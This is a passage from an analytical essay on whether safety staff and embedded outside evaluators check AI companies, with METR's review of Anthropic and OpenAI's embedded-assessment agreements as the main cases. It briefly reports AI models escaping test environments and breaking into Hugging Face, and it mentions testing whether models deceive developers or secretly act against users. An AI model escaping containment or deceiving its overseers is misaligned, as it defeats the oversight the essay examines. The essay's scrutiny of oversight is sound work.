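| Bank risk officer | The chief executive and the board, with some pressure from regulators | Partly, since the largest losses appear only in a crisis | Shareholders, then lenders and taxpayers |
| Safety-minded insider at an AI company | From a committee's veto to no formal power at all | Hardly, for the risk of catastrophe, but more easily for delays and spending | Mostly people outside the company |

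Activist directors succeed because shareholders with votes want the same thing they do. Christiano has no comparable group behind him at OpenAI, so he can't threaten to have his colleagues voted off the board. His position is closer to that of a German employee director, who has a seat and access to information but too few votes to win alone.

None of these studies covers anyone who can stop a product launch, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, or a body that elects most of the board, as Anthropic's trust does. The finding that minority directors rarely win arguments when a lot of money is at stake is therefore weak evidence about those two bodies. It applies much better to a single director, an adviser or the head of a safety team.

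Activist investors might work against safety-minded insiders. Companies spent less on research after activist directors joined, and a hedge fund might see a large safety team as an easy saving. Anthropic's special shares protect it from an activist campaign, but a listed AI company with ordinary shares would be more exposed.

AI companies can make promises and not carry them out about as easily as companies in the 1980s could with pay plans. A reporting rule like the one for buybacks would have shown within a quarter whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting its promised computing power. But safety spending is harder to define than a share purchase, so a company that had to report it could include work that mainly makes its products more useful. The figure also would not show how dangerous the company's models were.

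Bank researchers could test their index because the 2008 crisis hit dozens of banks at once and showed which had been careless. No comparable event has tested AI companies. Until one does, researchers have to rely on smaller failures, such as models escaping their test environments, and a company that looks harder for them may report more.

The most important difference is probably who bears the harm. Bank shareholders have a strong interest in good risk management because they lose a lot of money in a crisis. Even so, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had higher share returns only during the crisis, not in ordinary years. An AI company's investors would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have even less reason to reward caution in advance. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause would give investors more reason to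 care, though no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

The risk that other staff will become less careful applies more directly to AI companies. Schuett and colleagues also saw this risk in ethics boards. The bank studies suggest that it is greatest when a safety team has a prominent title but little authority.

Researchers could easily adapt Ellul and Yerramilli's index to AI companies by recording whether each company has an executive responsible only for safety, how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's, whether the board's safety committee includes an AI specialist, and how often that committee meets. OpenAI's committee has two such specialists, and Anthropic's had none in October 2026. There are too few AI companies for researchers to estimate from the scores how much safety staff reduce risk, but they could track whether a company's safety staff were gaining or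 losing standing from year to year.

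## Whether insiders reassure outsiders, and how to check them

The more insiders reassure the public, job candidates, investors and regulators, the more cover they give an AI company. Some well-known studies measure how a reputation for responsibility affects these audiences, but they are about ordinary corporate responsibility, such as charitable giving, not AI safety staff.

### The public and job candidates

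The American public doesn't seem very reassured. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By then the leading companies had safety teams and published safety frameworks, and OpenAI had its board committee. Confidence might have been lower without these measures, so the survey doesn't rule out that safety-minded insiders give companies cover.

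An experiment could measure how much a safety committee reassures outsiders. Researchers could show people the same news story about a launch, but tell some readers that a safety committee had reviewed the model and others that the committee could have stopped the launch. If both additions raised trust equally, readers would be crediting an advisory committee with a power it didn't have.

Job candidates respond to an employer's reputation. Daniel Greening and Daniel Turban (2000) found in an experiment that people were more willing to pursue jobs at companies with good social records. Vanessa Burbano (2016) found that workers on online job platforms asked for less pay after reading about the employer's social responsibility. If AI researchers behave the same way, a respected safety team makes hiring easier for the whole company, including the teams that make models more capable.

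Job moves in the industry fit this idea but don't prove it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. But Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were becoming more valuable, which may have drawn engineers too. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask people why they accepted or refused offers.

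### Investors

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) studied 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003 to see whether a good reputation protects a company's share price after bad news. Companies that had supported causes benefiting society at large lost less value than others. Treating customers, suppliers and other trading partners well gave no such protection. The researchers proposed that investors are more likely to see a generous company's offence as a mistake than as a sign of bad character.

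Published research on catastrophic risk resembles the first kind of activity, while filters that protect a chatbot's paying customers resemble the second. An AI company known for such research might therefore get a milder reaction from investors after an accident. Investors are right to forgive a careful company more readily, so the milder reaction would be cover only if the company was no more careful than its rivals. OpenAI had no public share price when its models broke into Hugging Face, so nobody could run this test on it. Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026, so its next serious incident will be easier to study.

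### Regulators and legislators

AI companies have cited their own safety work when arguing against strict rules. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against a change to the AI Act that could have classed its systems as high-risk. In a paper for the officials, OpenAI described its safeguards at length and implied they were enough. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate". The draft that the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for that result. OpenAI relied more on its policies than on the names of its staff, but its staff had built the safeguards it described.

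The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 is weaker evidence. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing mainly that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Anthropic first asked legislators to let companies design their own plans and to punish them only after a catastrophe, which would have left more to internal oversight. After amendments, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the veto doesn't show that safety staff had reassured him.

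Insiders also worked against their companies' position. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Californian politicians that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Christiano's warning on joining OpenAI's board also gave outsiders reasons to worry, and insiders who speak this bluntly can reduce trust in a company more than their presence increases it.

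Even a well-connected recruit can make legislators suspicious. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter to the UK's AI minister, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research agency, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in.

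The clearest case of officials relying on insiders is OpenAI's restructuring. Two attorneys general allowed it on conditions that included a veto for its safety committee, so they relied on a written power more than on anyone's reputation. The federal government's leniency seems to have other causes. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, but there is little sign that it did so because it trusted their safety staff.

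### METR's growing access to Anthropic

Outsiders who cannot tell how far to trust insiders can try to check the company themselves. They usually did this by testing a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, called for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

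METR, the nonprofit evaluator, gained this kind of access gradually. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. Anthropic planned a revision, and METR updated its review to cover the changes. An outside reviewer thus got Anthropic to change its published argument, though not necessarily its conduct.

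At that stage Anthropic still had considerable control over what METR published. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

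The terms improved in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that its six members had company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings but can still require redactions.

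### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's largest assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

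METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

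METR also compared these data with what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in the public version of its risk report but put it below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was also just below two, but there it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Chan and Huamani reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

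The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered for the threshold on AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's scaling policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later, but it cited its expectations of future models, so METR's influence on the decision is uncertain.

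This is the best evidence that outsiders were more reassured than they should have been. Anthropic's staff had written down their doubts, but the public statement omitted them and was firmer. The statement matched the company's central estimate, so it may not have been meant to mislead. But readers who trusted it because safety-minded people run Anthropic would have been too confident.

Readers now have to trust METR instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed nothing from the earlier review,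 even though it could have vetoed that one and could not veto this one. The likely reason for the difference is that METR had seen far more secrets the second time.

The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that White's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. METR's presence at Anthropic had given Byrne a reason to ask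 harder questions, and he requested a confidential copy by 11 December.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Their terms are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warned that Transluce's access was not comparable to an employee's.

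The table compares METR's November assessment at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal data on unreleased models and interviews, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, with pre-approved staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and some internal tests |
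| Pay | None, but free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request |
| Delay | METR published a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
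| Publication | METR's own conclusions, with a note of important redactions | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report, with nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

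The limits on talking to staff may matter most. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee who saw OpenAI dismiss Tomek Korbak after his work with METR may not want to ask for approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

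On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models would secretly act against users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo used that right within three weeks.

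### Can assessors become cover?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before METR's November findings that embedding METR at Anthropic would create only the appearance of oversight. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

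METR's criticism of the August report partly answers this, since its friendships didn't stop it from contradicting the company in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors can legally demand records, while AI companies can refuse evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

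An assessor with little access can mislead people by finding nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 AI models have a serious hidden problem. Assessors with full access find 40 of them and give the other 60 models a clean report, though 10 of those 60 (17%) are dangerous. Assessors with narrow access find only 10 and give the other 90 a clean report, though 40 of those 90 (44%) are dangerous. A regulator who mistakes the narrow review for the full one will badly underestimate the risk, even if every assessor is honest.

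Publishing the limits of a review reduces this danger for people who read the details, but for everyone else the assessors can still act as cover, much as a safety committee can. As a further protection, Transluce's agreement provides that its complete findings, including those on unreleased models that it cannot publish, will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has had to rely on the company's own staff for tests and reports. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. If the findings are bad, the committee will have outside evidence and can halt a release, although the public may not learn what the committee was told.
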